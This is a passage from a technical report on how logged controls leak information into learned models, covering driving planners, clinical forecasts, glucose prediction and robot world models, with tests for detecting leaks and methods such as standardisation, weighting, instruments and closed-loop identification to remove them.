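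The network succeeds partly because a car's current motion limits where it can be a second later. But the car's acceleration and turning rate also reflect what the driver is doing with the pedals and steering wheel. If the driver has seen a red light and begun to brake, the network can predict the stop from the braking, without any information about the light. When the planner itself drives, no driver has reacted to the light, so the input shows no braking unless the planner has already started to brake. The command reveals the future path more directly. Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds, so this input is computed from the path that the network has to predict.

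In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the inputs and still got an error of 0.35 metres. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, and 73.9 percent of the data is straight driving. When they blanked every camera image given to VAD-Base, its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect anything around it. When they halved the speed it received, the error was 3.19 metres.

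The ranking was different on other measures. The network without cameras planned paths that crossed the edge of the road in 2.93 percent of cases, compared with 1.59 percent for a version of UniAD that also received the car's motion as input.

Letting a planner drive is a truer change of policy, because the planner then produces the motion it later receives as input. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveMLP* that Diffusion Planner, which learned from recorded drives, loses nearly 10 points in such tests when it also receives the car's own motion. The same inputs help their own planner, which practised driving in a simulator during training. The information itself is therefore useful, and the harm comes from what a planner learns about it from recorded drives.

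#### How researchers test planners now

Distance from the recorded path is much less trusted than it was as a measure of how well a planner drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with scores from tests in which the planner drives. The rank correlation across seven planners was −0.36, where a perfect predictor would give −1. With so few planners, that result is indistinguishable from zero.

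Most comparisons now use NAVSIM, which also starts from recorded scenes but simulates each four-second plan and penalises collisions, lack of progress and leaving the road. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and driving-test scores among eight planners. A second version adds artificial camera views from positions near the one the human driver reached after four seconds, to test whether the planner can recover from a small deviation. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), scores with these views accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in driving scores among 83 planners, compared with 70 percent without them.

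Recorded scenes can miss large failures even when the correlation across many planners is good. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading planners only on turns. From recorded scenes, they produced acceptable plans for 86 to 95 percent of the turns. When they drove in three simulators built from real recordings, they completed only 9 to 68 percent, depending on the planner and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The replayed human drives passed 88 to 100 percent. Gao and colleagues explain that NAVSIM tests only situations at or near those the human driver reached.

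This gap alone is not evidence of a leak, because much of it seems to come from small errors that a human driver would not have made. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction, planners failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had completed without the rotation.

Reliance on the car's own motion has persisted in newer models, however. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. In scenes with road works, crowds or odd behaviour by other vehicles, removing the car's motion history changed the distance the model planned to drive about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. In recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, 2.5 percent of its plans ran into the object. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane, 58.1 percent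 did, although a simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal state almost perfectly.

The two percentages come from tasks of different difficulty, because most of the recorded objects were cars parked at the kerb and required no braking. Cercola and colleagues think tests on recorded drives miss the fault because human drivers seldom end up having to brake hard for something standing in their lane, so the logs contain few such moments.

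*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using at least one test based on real logs and one in which the planner drives and other road users react. The second kind needs checking too. Bench2Drive, now the default test of that kind, passes each plan to a controller that turns it into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that this controller often replaced the planner's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When they prevented this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed. With the original controller, a program that ignored all its sensors and drove towards the next route point at a constant five metres per second scored 48.57.

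## Tests that expose reliance on the leak

Letting a planner drive in a simulator changes the policy directly, but few developers have a good simulator of their system. The five tests below run from least to most demanding, starting with an extra training run and ending with a small experiment. Because different processes can produce identical logs, each test needs at least one fact from outside the data, such as how strongly a drug acts or when the doctor changed the dose.

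### Fitting with and without the control

The developer trains the model twice, once with all its inputs and once without the control signal, and compares the errors on held-out data. Someone who knows the system then judges whether the control's physical effect could explain any improvement from including it.

In a linear system, we can make this judgement with a short calculation. Suppose one more unit of the control changes the target by $b$, and the control has variance $v$ left over once the model has its other inputs. Without a leak, adding the control lowers the mean squared error by $b^2 v$. A larger reduction means the control also carries information about the state.

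In the heated room, one unit of heating warms the room by 0.3 and the heating has a variance of 0.5, so its effect could explain a drop in error of $0.3^2 \times 0.5 = 0.045$. Adding the heating to a model with no other inputs lowers the error by 0.211, nearly five times as much. In the clotting example, the new dose has had no time to act, so $b$ is zero and the whole drop in error, from 0.333 to 0.143, comes from the leak. A hospital won't know $b$ exactly, but the test still works if the drop exceeds what a pharmacologist's largest plausible estimate of the dose's effect could explain.

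A small gain proves much less. In feedback loops, the leak and the control's effect often have opposite signs, because people raise a control to counter a change they expect. If the noise in the model's thermometer has a variance of 0.23, the leak is almost exactly as large as the heater's effect and cancels it, so the heating seems useless.

A large gain from adding an input is a reason to suspect that input, but a developer who selects inputs by how much they improve performance will keep it. *LeakBench* (2026), an audit of AI agents that build clinical risk models, tested forward selection, a simple procedure that adds input variables one by one. The procedure selected variables recorded after the time of the forecast because they improved the AUROC on validation data.

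### Predicting something the control could not have changed

When the target comes after the control is set, its dependence on the control combines the control's effect with the leak. If the target was settled before anyone set the control, the control can't have affected it, so any dependence that remains after accounting for the other inputs is leak.

Heparin records may contain suitable targets because laboratory results arrive late. A nurse draws blood at 1:50, the doctor raises the dose at 2:00, and the result comes back at 3:00. The developer trains one model to estimate that result from everything known before 2:00, and another from the same inputs plus the new dose. If the dose improves the estimate, the doctor was reacting to information missing from the other inputs.

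The room example shows why this can work better than the previous test. Suppose the model estimates the current temperature from the last temperature and heater setting, with an error of 0.338. Adding the new heater setting, which the thermostat chose in response to the current temperature, lowers the error to 0.252, a 25 percent reduction that comes entirely from the leak.

If the target is the next temperature instead, this comparison does not expose the leak, even though the leak is large enough to give the model's heating effect the wrong sign. Adding the setting lowers the error only from 0.576 to 0.565, and this gain of 0.011 is smaller than the 0.030 that the heater's effect could explain.

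False alarms have several possible causes. Today's dose usually resembles yesterday's, which did affect the earlier blood sample, so both models must include past doses as inputs. Timestamps can also be wrong, as when a nurse starts an infusion at 1:30 and enters it at 2:00. And if the analyst fits a straight line to a curved relation, the control may improve the fit only because it correlates with the curvature that the line misses.

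A clean result doesn't rule out a leak about later events. For example, a pilot's turn to avoid a storm ahead carries little information about any delay so far, but it still carries information about the arrival time.

### Removing what people recorded after they reacted

For each record, the developer finds the earliest sign that somebody recognised the problem, such as an order for antibiotics. The developer then discards everything logged from that moment on and scores the model's earlier forecasts. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests the model was relying on people's reactions. In the sepsis study, this kind of cutoff lowered the AUROC of Epic's original model from 0.62 to 0.47.

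Treatments are the most obvious inputs to check, but *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) lists others that can reflect a clinician's judgement, including unplanned lactate tests, scans, consultations and how often staff take observations. Blanking out a test result may not be enough, because the model can still learn from whether anyone ordered the test, as one model did from the pneumonia records.

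A cutoff that is too late leaves some of the reactions in the data, while one that is too early also removes ordinary measurements, and losing those makes the model perform worse. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends repeating the test with other signs of recognition. A baseline model without clinicians' orders, like the one in the sepsis study, helps account for the lost data.

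Even a model that doesn't use orders as inputs may be accurate because its forecasts come late. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out that fever or a fast heartbeat may have been recorded when sepsis was clinically obvious but not yet formally labeled. A forecast based on such signs contains no leak, but it is less useful to the clinician.

*LeakBench* includes an automatic check for information recorded after the time of the forecast. But such a check would not flag the heparin dose from two o'clock, because the doctor set it before the model made its forecast for four o'clock.

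### Changing the control and nothing else

The developer replaces the control in held-out records with several other values and keeps every other input fixed. The change in the forecast should roughly match the control's real effect in sign and size. In the clotting example, raising the dose by one unit lowers the estimate by 5/7, when the correct change is zero. In the room example, the model given only the heating predicts 0.65 degrees of cooling per unit of heating, when each unit warms the room by 0.3 degrees.

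This test needs little computing, but it requires knowing what the response should be. Insulin is well known to lower blood glucose, and carbohydrates to raise it. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) used this knowledge to compare two LSTM networks that forecast the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes.

Prendin and colleagues trained both networks on six weeks of one woman's glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, and tested them on the last ten days. The plain network received the insulin and carbohydrate figures as recorded. The other network first passed them through fixed filters that estimated how much insulin was still active and how much of the carbohydrate had yet to reach the blood. The table shows each network's root mean squared forecast error and the results of a dosing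 simulation.

| | Plain network | Network with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Error 30 minutes ahead | 21.43 mg/dl | 21.67 mg/dl |
| Error 60 minutes ahead | 33.16 mg/dl | 33.45 mg/dl |
| Overall effect of insulin on the forecast | Raises glucose | Lowers glucose |
| Median time in the healthy range, using 30-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 80.7% |
| Median time in the healthy range, using 60-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 79.2% |

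A developer judging by accuracy alone would narrowly prefer the plain network. Prendin and colleagues found the network's fault using SHAP, a method that divides each forecast into contributions from the inputs. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the plain network, high insulin tended to raise predicted glucose.

This is probably because people with diabetes inject insulin when they eat, in doses nearly proportional to the carbohydrates in the meal. This woman logged her meals carefully, so the main problem was separating two inputs that rise together. Another participant in the same dataset logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. In a record like that, an insulin dose may be the only sign of a meal, which makes it a true leak.

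Next, each network advised on extra insulin in a simulator fitted to the woman's own data. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180 mg/dl, a program tried several doses $i$ on the network and chose the one that minimised

$$(\hat g(i) - 120)^2 + 10\,i^2$$

where $\hat g(i)$ is the forecast and 120 is the target level. With the plain network the program never recommended a dose. If the forecast is already above 120 and rises with insulin, both terms grow with the dose, so zero is always the best choice. With the other network it recommended a median of one dose, and the time in the healthy range rose by about 20 percentage points without any dangerous lows.

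The program could only add insulin, so the plain network's fault left glucose high. If the program could also have reduced the pump's background supply, the same fault would have favoured a reduction, which would have made the high glucose worse. But the evidence covers only one patient and five periods after meals. The simulator also assumes that insulin lowers glucose, the same relation the filters helped the second network learn.

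Prendin and colleagues warn that SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs and cannot establish causes. Replacing the dose directly, as the dosing program did, comes closer to answering the question a doctor would ask. It still doesn't identify the cause of a wrong response, which could be a leak or too few examples of unusual doses.

A response with the right sign may also be far too weak. Iyer's rule-constrained world model predicted only 6 percent of the true change. The developer must also remove any input that the changed control would have altered. If the developer changes the noon heating but leaves the recorded one o'clock temperature in the inputs, the network receives a temperature that resulted from the original heating.

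### When the model ignores the control

Sometimes the forecast barely changes when the control changes. This is the opposite fault to a leak, because the model relies too little on the control. It can happen when the state predicts the usual action so well that the model doesn't need to use the action.

Robot world models are prone to it because they often learn from expert demonstrations. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a short proof. Let $T(z,a)$ be the true next state after action $a$ in state $z$, and suppose the expert always follows the rule $a = \pi(z)$. Now consider the predictor

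$$\hat T(z,a) = T(z, \pi(z))$$

A model that relies on the leak substitutes the expert's usual action for whatever action it receives. In the expert's records the two actions are the same, so the model's error is zero. One of the three models that fitted the thermostat's records equally well ignored the heating in the same way. By the excitation theorem, a little variation in the controls penalises this mistake only slightly.

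A developer can look for this danger by training a second model to predict the control from the other inputs. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) did this for sepsis treatment and found that patients' recorded states predicted treatment poorly, especially several hours ahead. Intravenous fluids were harder to predict than drugs that raise blood pressure. The paper interprets this as useful diversity in clinicians' choices, but some of the variation may reflect things clinicians saw but didn't record. In the clotting example, the dose has a variance of 0.373 that the bedside reading doesn't explain, and 0.213 of that comes from the doctor's reaction to clotting that the reading missed. A model is therefore less likely to ignore a control that is hard to predict, but that control may still carry a leak.

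#### Measuring sensitivity to the action

Nam and colleagues measured how far a world model's internal representation $\phi$ moves when somebody replaces the recorded action $a$ with alternatives $a'$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert_2$$

Here $s$ is what the model observes. The set typically contained nine actions, such as moves in eight directions and staying still. Sensitivity was lower where the task left the expert little choice. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards the block. A low score doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong, since some actions, such as pushing against a wall, really have little effect.

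*AnyGoal* also contains eight new tasks built from four standard ones. The positions and actions each appear in the training data, but many of their combinations are rare. To rule out vision errors, Nam and colleagues gave three simplified predictors the true physical state. Two were transformers, a common type of network, which received the action in different ways, and the third was a generative model. The table shows their short-term error on six of the new tasks as a multiple of their error on the original task.

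| New task | Handles the object? | Transformer, action adjusts its layers | Transformer, action is an extra input | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the T-block | No | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lay the T-block across the target | Yes | 476 | 116 | 70 |
| Push the T-block away from the target | Yes | 52 | 13 | 20 |
| Pull a peg out instead of inserting it | Yes | 54 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Move the gripper without moving the cube | No | 14 | 30 | 0.06 |
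| Grip the cube by opposite edges | Yes | 940 | 1,026 | 0.58 |

In the object-handling tasks, errors often grew by one to three orders of magnitude. The ratios are so large partly because the original errors were tiny. On the cube task, the first transformer's error rose from 0.000056 to about 0.053. The generative model's error fell from 0.052 to about 0.030, so its ratio of 0.58 reflects a high original error more than robustness.

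Planning suffered less than one would expect from the ratios. With the first transformer, success fell from 93 percent on the original pushing task to 71 percent when the block had to lie across the target. The drop was much larger for the peg, from 74 to 17 percent. Ignored actions did not cause all of these failures. Nam and colleagues explain that an action's effect during contact depends on how the objects meet, so a new kind of contact may require extrapolation.

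#### Shuffling the actions

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use a simpler measure, the *action-shuffle ratio*. They shuffle the actions among the records in a batch and divide the resulting one-step error by the error with the correct actions. The ratio is 1 if the model ignores actions, and they count a model as ignoring actions if its ratio is below 1.1.

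A world model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated tasks, had a ratio of 1.12 on ten tasks absent from training, just above the threshold. Sampling the training tasks equally raised the ratio to 1.29, and further training on records of people freely playing with the new tasks raised it to 2.42. The ratio also depends on the test records. The original model scored 1.08 on expert records alone. If the actions in a batch are nearly identical, shuffling them changes little, and even a correct model scores close to 1.

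A leak also raises the ratio, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a model is sound. In the clotting example, shuffling the doses among patients raises the error from 0.143 to 0.959, a ratio of 6.7. A model that had learned only the dose's effect, which is zero here, would score exactly 1. The ratio is therefore a test for ignored actions and should not be used as a general score for how well a model has learned the effects of its controls.

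#### Actions that should fail

A robot world model can also ignore the action by predicting success whatever the robot does. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. In a pilot study, human annotators judged whether the predicted videos still showed success.

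| Model | Success predicted for actions that should fail |
|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 50.0% |
| Happy Horse | 35.7% |
| DreamDojo-2B | 23.3% |
| DreamDojo-14B | 15.0% |

The individual figures are doubtful. These values come from the paper's table, but the text gives 62.1 percent for Happy Horse and describes Wan2.1's rate as lower. False successes were common according to both the table and the text.

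The main experiment used automatic judges, which agreed with human annotators more than 85 percent of the time. Further training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot raised DreamDojo-2B's task-completion score from 14 to 92 but lowered its score for correctly showing failure from 48.7 to 23.1, a decline that a developer who measured only successful tasks would have missed.

A poor video generator can pass this test by accident, because its videos don't show a recognisable success. Yang and colleagues raise this problem with Wan2.1, which made physically plausible videos only 6.9 percent of the time in a pilot. They also assume that actions designed to fail always do, although a robot with half its usual grip might still hold a light object. Carrying out the altered actions would show whether they fail.

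### Scoring under a changed policy

The most direct test uses changed-policy data. A simulator is usually the easiest source because it can start many times from the same state. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,750 action sequences through a robot simulator and compared the results with world models' predictions. The sequences included expert actions, altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, actions from a learned policy, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements.

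All six models trained on expert data did worse on the other actions. Their scores, which combine error in the predicted gripper path with a penalty for broken video, rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. The path error alone rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, so broken video accounted for only part of the increase. Chen and colleagues conclude that tests on expert actions alone understate these failures.

A simulation can show that a type of network exploits a leak, as Belogolovsky and colleagues' dosing simulation did. But it contains only the hidden signs its designer wrote into it, so it can't show whether a particular hospital's log contains a leak.

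*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by comparing world models' predictions with recordings of real robots, using the same starting images and actions. About 40 percent of the attempts in the human-operated episodes were failures, so a model that always predicts success would do badly. Another 60 episodes used actions from a learned policy, which hesitated and corrected itself in ways that human operators didn't. Some predictions followed the robot's arm accurately but got the outcome wrong, for instance by showing a successful grasp when the real gripper had missed. A test that compares only arm movements would pass some of these faulty models.

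Another hospital can supply data collected under a different policy without an experiment, but the hospitals may also differ in other ways. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* lists differences in how sites define variables, how common the causes of a disease are and how local processes work. It also describes a model that still failed at other sites after an information leak was corrected. The second model described in the previous section, which omits the control, helps to separate the effects of these differences from those of a leak.

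#### A small randomised trial

Randomising the control avoids most of these differences and can require few records. Thirty randomly chosen doses would be enough to distinguish processes A and B, which had identical logs in the previous section. The model's errors of about 0.96 and 0.14 would have standard errors of about 0.25 and 0.04.

The random changes can be added to the usual policy instead of replacing it. Suppose an engineer makes random adjustments to the thermostat's setting at 200 well-spaced moments, with a fifth of the heating's usual variance. Comparing the adjustments with the next temperatures would estimate the heater's effect with a standard error of about 0.22, which is precise enough to distinguish the true effect of 0.3 from the model's −0.65. Smaller adjustments disturb the room less but need more repetitions, about twice as many for half the variance.

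In a hospital, doctors could randomise only among doses they consider acceptable. The trial would provide little evidence about more extreme doses, and a small trial could miss a moderate leak or a fault that affects only a few patients.

Error may also rise under the new policy because the target has become harder to predict, as the room's temperature did under random heating. Retraining the model on part of the new data gives an estimate of the error now achievable. If the original model's error is close to that estimate, the policy has made the task harder but has not exposed a fault in the model.

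### Which test catches which fault

The last column covers models that have learned the usual pattern correctly but fail on rare combinations of state and control.

| Test | Leak | Ignored control | Poor extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with and without the control | Yes, if the gain is too large for the physical effect; misses leaks that the effect cancels | Weak hint at most, since a redundant control also adds nothing | No |
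| Predict something the control could not have changed | Yes, if the control reveals the past state; misses leaks about later events only | No | No |
| Remove what people recorded after reacting | Yes, if the cutoff is right and a comparison model allows for the lost data | No | No |
| Change only the control | Shows a wrong response but not its cause | Yes, where the control should matter | Only where someone knows the correct response |
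| Score under a changed policy | Yes, with a comparison model to rule out other changes | Yes, if the new controls differ enough | Yes, within the range of the new data |

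## Changing the data or the model so that only the control's effect is learned

Once a test has revealed a leak, the developer can drop the control, record more of what the decision-maker saw, vary the control independently, restrict how the model uses it, or change what the model is trained to predict. Each option requires something the ordinary log lacks, such as a new column in the records or a known property of the drug.

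### Leaving the control out

A model that doesn't receive the control can't use it as evidence. In the clotting example, the forecast from the bedside reading alone has an error of 0.333, regardless of how the doctor chooses doses. Leaving out the new dose loses nothing of value, because it has had no time to act. The same is true of leaving out a test order, which can't change an infection.

If the control does affect the target, leaving it out only moves the policy into the other weights. The heated room follows $y(t+1) = 0.95\,y(t) + 0.3\,u(t) + w(t)$, and its thermostat sets $u(t) = -0.5\,y(t) + b(t)$. A model that receives only the temperature learns a weight of

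$$0.95 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.80$$

This number describes the room and the thermostat together. Suppose the room is ten degrees too cold and the boiler breaks down. After ten steps, the model predicts that the room will be $10 \times 0.80^{10} \approx 1.1$ degrees too cold, but it will still be $10 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 6.0$ degrees too cold. The forecast is right for a working thermostat, so leaving heating out of the model's inputs is acceptable if forecasts are only needed while the thermostat works. The pneumonia models had the same weakness because their inputs did not include intensive care.

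A designer who removes a control also has to look for other columns that contain much of the same information. For example, a model can infer much of the infusion rate from the total fluid a patient has received.

### Recording what the decision-maker saw

Suppose a hospital starts recording whether a heparin patient's calf is swollen. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the swelling. The doctor raises the infusion for 90 percent of them and for 10 percent of the others. These are the average aPTT results at the next test:

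| | Infusion raised | Infusion unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf | 50 seconds (180 patients) | 40 seconds (20 patients) |
| No swelling | 70 seconds (80 patients) | 60 seconds (720 patients) |

In both groups, raising the infusion adds 10 seconds to the clotting time. Without the swelling column, the average is 56.2 seconds for the 260 patients whose infusion was raised and 59.5 for the rest, so the drug seems to speed up clotting.

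*Standardisation* corrects this by weighting each group's average by the group's share of the whole population. If the doctor raised everyone's infusion, the overall average would be $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 70 = 66$ seconds. If the doctor left everyone's infusion unchanged, it would be $0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 60 = 56$ seconds. This is the what-if formula from the start of the report, with $p(s)$ in place of $p(s \mid u)$.

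*Weighting* gets the same answer by counting each patient in inverse proportion to the chance of the treatment they received. The 180 swollen patients with a raised infusion count 1/0.9 times each, for a total of 200, and the 80 patients without swelling whose infusion was also raised count ten times each, for a total of 800. The weighted average is again 66. This answer depends heavily on those 80 patients, whom the doctor treated against habit. If there had been only eight, each would count a hundred times, and one odd result could change the answer. If there had been none, the log would contain no evidence about raising the infusion in patients without swelling.

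Boyer and colleagues describe both routes and apply the same calculations to a model's held-out errors to estimate the error it would have if everyone received a given treatment. The estimate is valid even for a badly specified model, and they also recommend using it to choose between models. Unlike ordinary tuning, a search guided by this estimate would not favour the leakiest candidate, provided that the records include the reasons for treatment.

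However, adjusting for every available column isn't safe. A bleed reported an hour after a dose increase may result from the increase, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the model is supposed to learn. Boyer and colleagues leave the choice of columns to people who know the subject.

#### Reasons that are on record but unavailable to the live model

Call workers in American child-welfare offices decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, based partly on what the caller tells them. The office records the call, but its software can't analyse speech quickly enough for a risk score to use it. Race may also have influenced past decisions, and the office doesn't want it as an input. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* that developers commonly delete columns containing such information before training,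 which can badly bias the model. Guessing the missing information from the remaining inputs doesn't help, because the guess adds no new information.

They solve this by training two models. The first learns from all the columns, using only cases that received the decision in question. The second learns to predict the first model's output from the columns that will be available live. In the heparin table, the first model would predict 50 or 70 seconds after a raised infusion, depending on the swelling. The second, which has no other information about the patient, would predict 66.

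A refinement replaces the first model's output $\hat\mu$ with

$$\hat\mu + \frac{\mathbb{1}[A=a]}{\hat\pi}\,(Y - \hat\mu)$$

Here $Y$ is the actual outcome, $\hat\pi$ is the estimated chance of decision $a$, and the fraction is zero for cases that received another decision. The correction averages to zero if $\hat\mu$ is right, and it cancels $\hat\mu$'s error on average if $\hat\mu$ is wrong but $\hat\pi$ is right. The method is called *doubly robust* because only one of the two estimates has to be right.

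On more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the mean squared error was 0.290 with the usual practice, 0.249 with two-stage training and 0.248 with the doubly robust version. Coston and colleagues estimated these errors with a similar adjustment, so the figures depend on the records containing everything that affected both the workers' decisions and the outcomes. But in simulations with weak confounding and a noisy type of model, the usual practice did best.

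#### Long forecasts and advance knowledge

For a system that runs through time, the log needs to include the controller's inputs at every step. Suppose it contains every temperature, and the task is to forecast the temperature two steps ahead from the current temperature and the next two heater settings. A model trained directly on this task gives the second setting a weight of −0.18, because that setting carries information about the temperature in between. A model trained to forecast one step ahead learns the correct weights, 0.95 and 0.3, because it forecasts the in-between temperature, to which the thermostat reacted, separately. The developer can then run this model forward by feeding each forecast into the next along with the planned heating, although small errors can build up over many steps.

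Even a complete record of the state is insufficient if the decision-maker knows what is coming. Suppose a caretaker listens to the weather forecast and turns the heating up by half a unit for every degree of cooling the weather is about to cause. The control is now $u = -0.5\,y - 0.5\,w + b$. Given the exact temperature, the regression weight on the heating is

$$0.3 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.3375}{0.25 \times 0.3375 + 0.25} \approx -0.20$$

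The remedy is to record the weather forecast that the caretaker heard. A better thermometer wouldn't help.

### Varying the control independently

If nobody can list the reasons behind past controls, the model needs training data in which some of the variation in the controls is unrelated to those reasons. Choosing doses at random is the cleanest way to get this variation. Adding a little random variation to the usual policy also works, provided that the developer logs the random part separately, as with the manual adjustments to the room's heating.

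#### Records from several policies

Data from a second hospital can weaken a leak even if neither hospital randomises. In the clotting example, the model learned a weight of −0.714 for the dose when every record came from doctors with a slope of −0.8. The next table shows the effect of replacing half of these records with records made under another policy. The model is linear, and its inputs don't include which policy produced a record.

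| Slopes in the training records | Weight on the dose | Error at slope −0.8 | Error at slope 0 | Error at slope +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 only | −0.714 | 0.143 | 0.633 | 1.776 |
| Half −0.8, half 0 | −0.357 | 0.204 | 0.367 | 0.694 |
| Half −0.8, half +0.8 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Adding records from a fixed schedule halves the weight on the dose but doesn't remove it. The leak disappears in the last row only because the two policies happen to be exact opposites. If the hospital's name is among the inputs, a flexible model can learn a separate leak for each hospital, and the leaks no longer cancel. The method also requires patients at both hospitals to respond to the drug in the same way.

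#### Outside sources of variation

An *instrument* is an outside influence that changes the control, is unrelated to the hidden state, and affects the target only through the control. In the heated room, the electricity price might be an instrument if people turn the heating down when power is expensive. The heater's effect is then the covariance of the price with the next temperature, divided by the covariance of the price with the heating.

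The method is fragile when the instrument moves the control only slightly. Let the price have variance 1 and a covariance of −0.1 with the heating. If prices also tend to be slightly higher when the room is cold, with a correlation of −0.02, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times (-0.02) + 0.3 \times (-0.1)}{-0.1} = 0.49$$

instead of 0.3. A thousand records would be too few to distinguish that correlation from zero. In a hospital, the doctor on duty could be an instrument if some doctors habitually give more heparin, but only if chance decides which patients they see.

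#### How engineers use feedback data

Engineers often have to model a plant while its controller is running, because switching the controller off would be unsafe. Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) brought the common methods for doing this into one framework and compared how they behave with large amounts of data. Course material from Linköping University sorts the methods into direct, indirect and joint input-output approaches.

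The direct approach fits the output to the logged input and past outputs as if there were no feedback. For the room, this means regressing the next temperature on the current temperature and the heating, which gives the correct 0.95 and 0.3. The temperature term matters because it also accounts for the lingering effect of past weather. Engineers call the part of a model that describes such disturbances the *noise model*. If an analyst leaves it out and fits the temperature to the history of the heating alone, the weight on the latest setting is about −0.49. According to the Linköping material, the model must therefore be able to describe both the true system and the true noise. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between input and noise, and show how to set up the noise model to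 avoid it. The direct approach doesn't require knowing the thermostat's rule, but it fails when the caretaker has heard the weather forecast.

The indirect approach starts from an outside signal whose values the analyst knows, such as the manual adjustments $b$. Pelckmans (2010) describes two steps: model how the output of the whole loop responds to that signal, then use the known controller to work back to the system. Putting the thermostat's rule into the room's equation gives

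$$y(t+1) = 0.80\,y(t) + 0.3\,b(t) + w(t)$$

A regression on the temperature and the adjustments gives coefficients of 0.80 and 0.3. The analyst then removes the thermostat's contribution and recovers $0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.95$. Wrongly assuming a thermostat gain of −0.8 would give 1.04, which implies that an unheated room drifts ever further from the desired temperature. According to Pelckmans, the method's drawback is that the analyst must know the controller and the outside signal. An engineer can look up a thermostat's gain, but there is no such number to look up when the controller is a doctor.

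The joint approach treats the heating and the temperature as two outputs of the loop. In its two-stage version, the analyst first predicts the heating from the manual adjustments, then fits the temperature to that prediction. The prediction includes only heating that came from the adjustments, so it can't include a reaction to the room. This again gives 0.3, and the analyst needs neither the thermostat's rule nor the caretaker's knowledge of the weather. The simplest form of this approach is the instrument calculation with $b$ as the instrument.

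The simple instrument estimate is less precise. With 200 steps of data from the room, its standard error is about 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the direct approach. An engineer who is confident that the log contains everything the controller reacted to should therefore prefer the direct approach.

### Decoupling the control inside the model

In NESDE, the forecaster that Belogolovsky and colleagues built, a dose can change the predicted state but can't act as a measurement of it. Between blood tests, the state follows the linear equation given earlier, in which $A$ describes how the state returns to its resting level. The infusion $u$ enters only through the term $Bu$, where $B$ is its supposed effect. When a test result $\hat Y$ arrives, the model corrects its estimate $\mu$ to

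$$\mu' = \mu + K(\hat Y - H\mu), \qquad K = \Sigma H^\top (H \Sigma H^\top + R)^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, $H$ picks out the part of the state that the test measures, and $R$ is the test's noise. Suppose the model predicts an aPTT of 60 seconds with a variance of 100, and the test's noise has a variance of 25. Then $K = 100/125 = 0.8$. If the result is 50 seconds, the estimate moves to 52 and its variance falls to 20.

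The infusion rate doesn't appear in this correction. If the doctor raises the infusion rate, $Bu$ shifts the forecast towards slower clotting over the next hours. The change doesn't affect the uncertainty within an interval, whereas a new measurement would reduce it.

Decoupling sets $K$ for the heating to zero. Without it, the same formula gives −0.505 for a filter that treats the heater setting as a reading of the room's temperature and whose last real reading is one step old. This is the leak calculated earlier, where each extra unit of heating implied a room about half a degree colder than expected.

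#### How the fitted effect can still go wrong

Decoupling determines how the model uses a dose once it has learned $A$ and $B$. Belogolovsky and colleagues assume in their forecasting problem that the control does not depend on the state, but a doctor's doses do. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to lower the forecast error, so it can put some of the leak into $B$.

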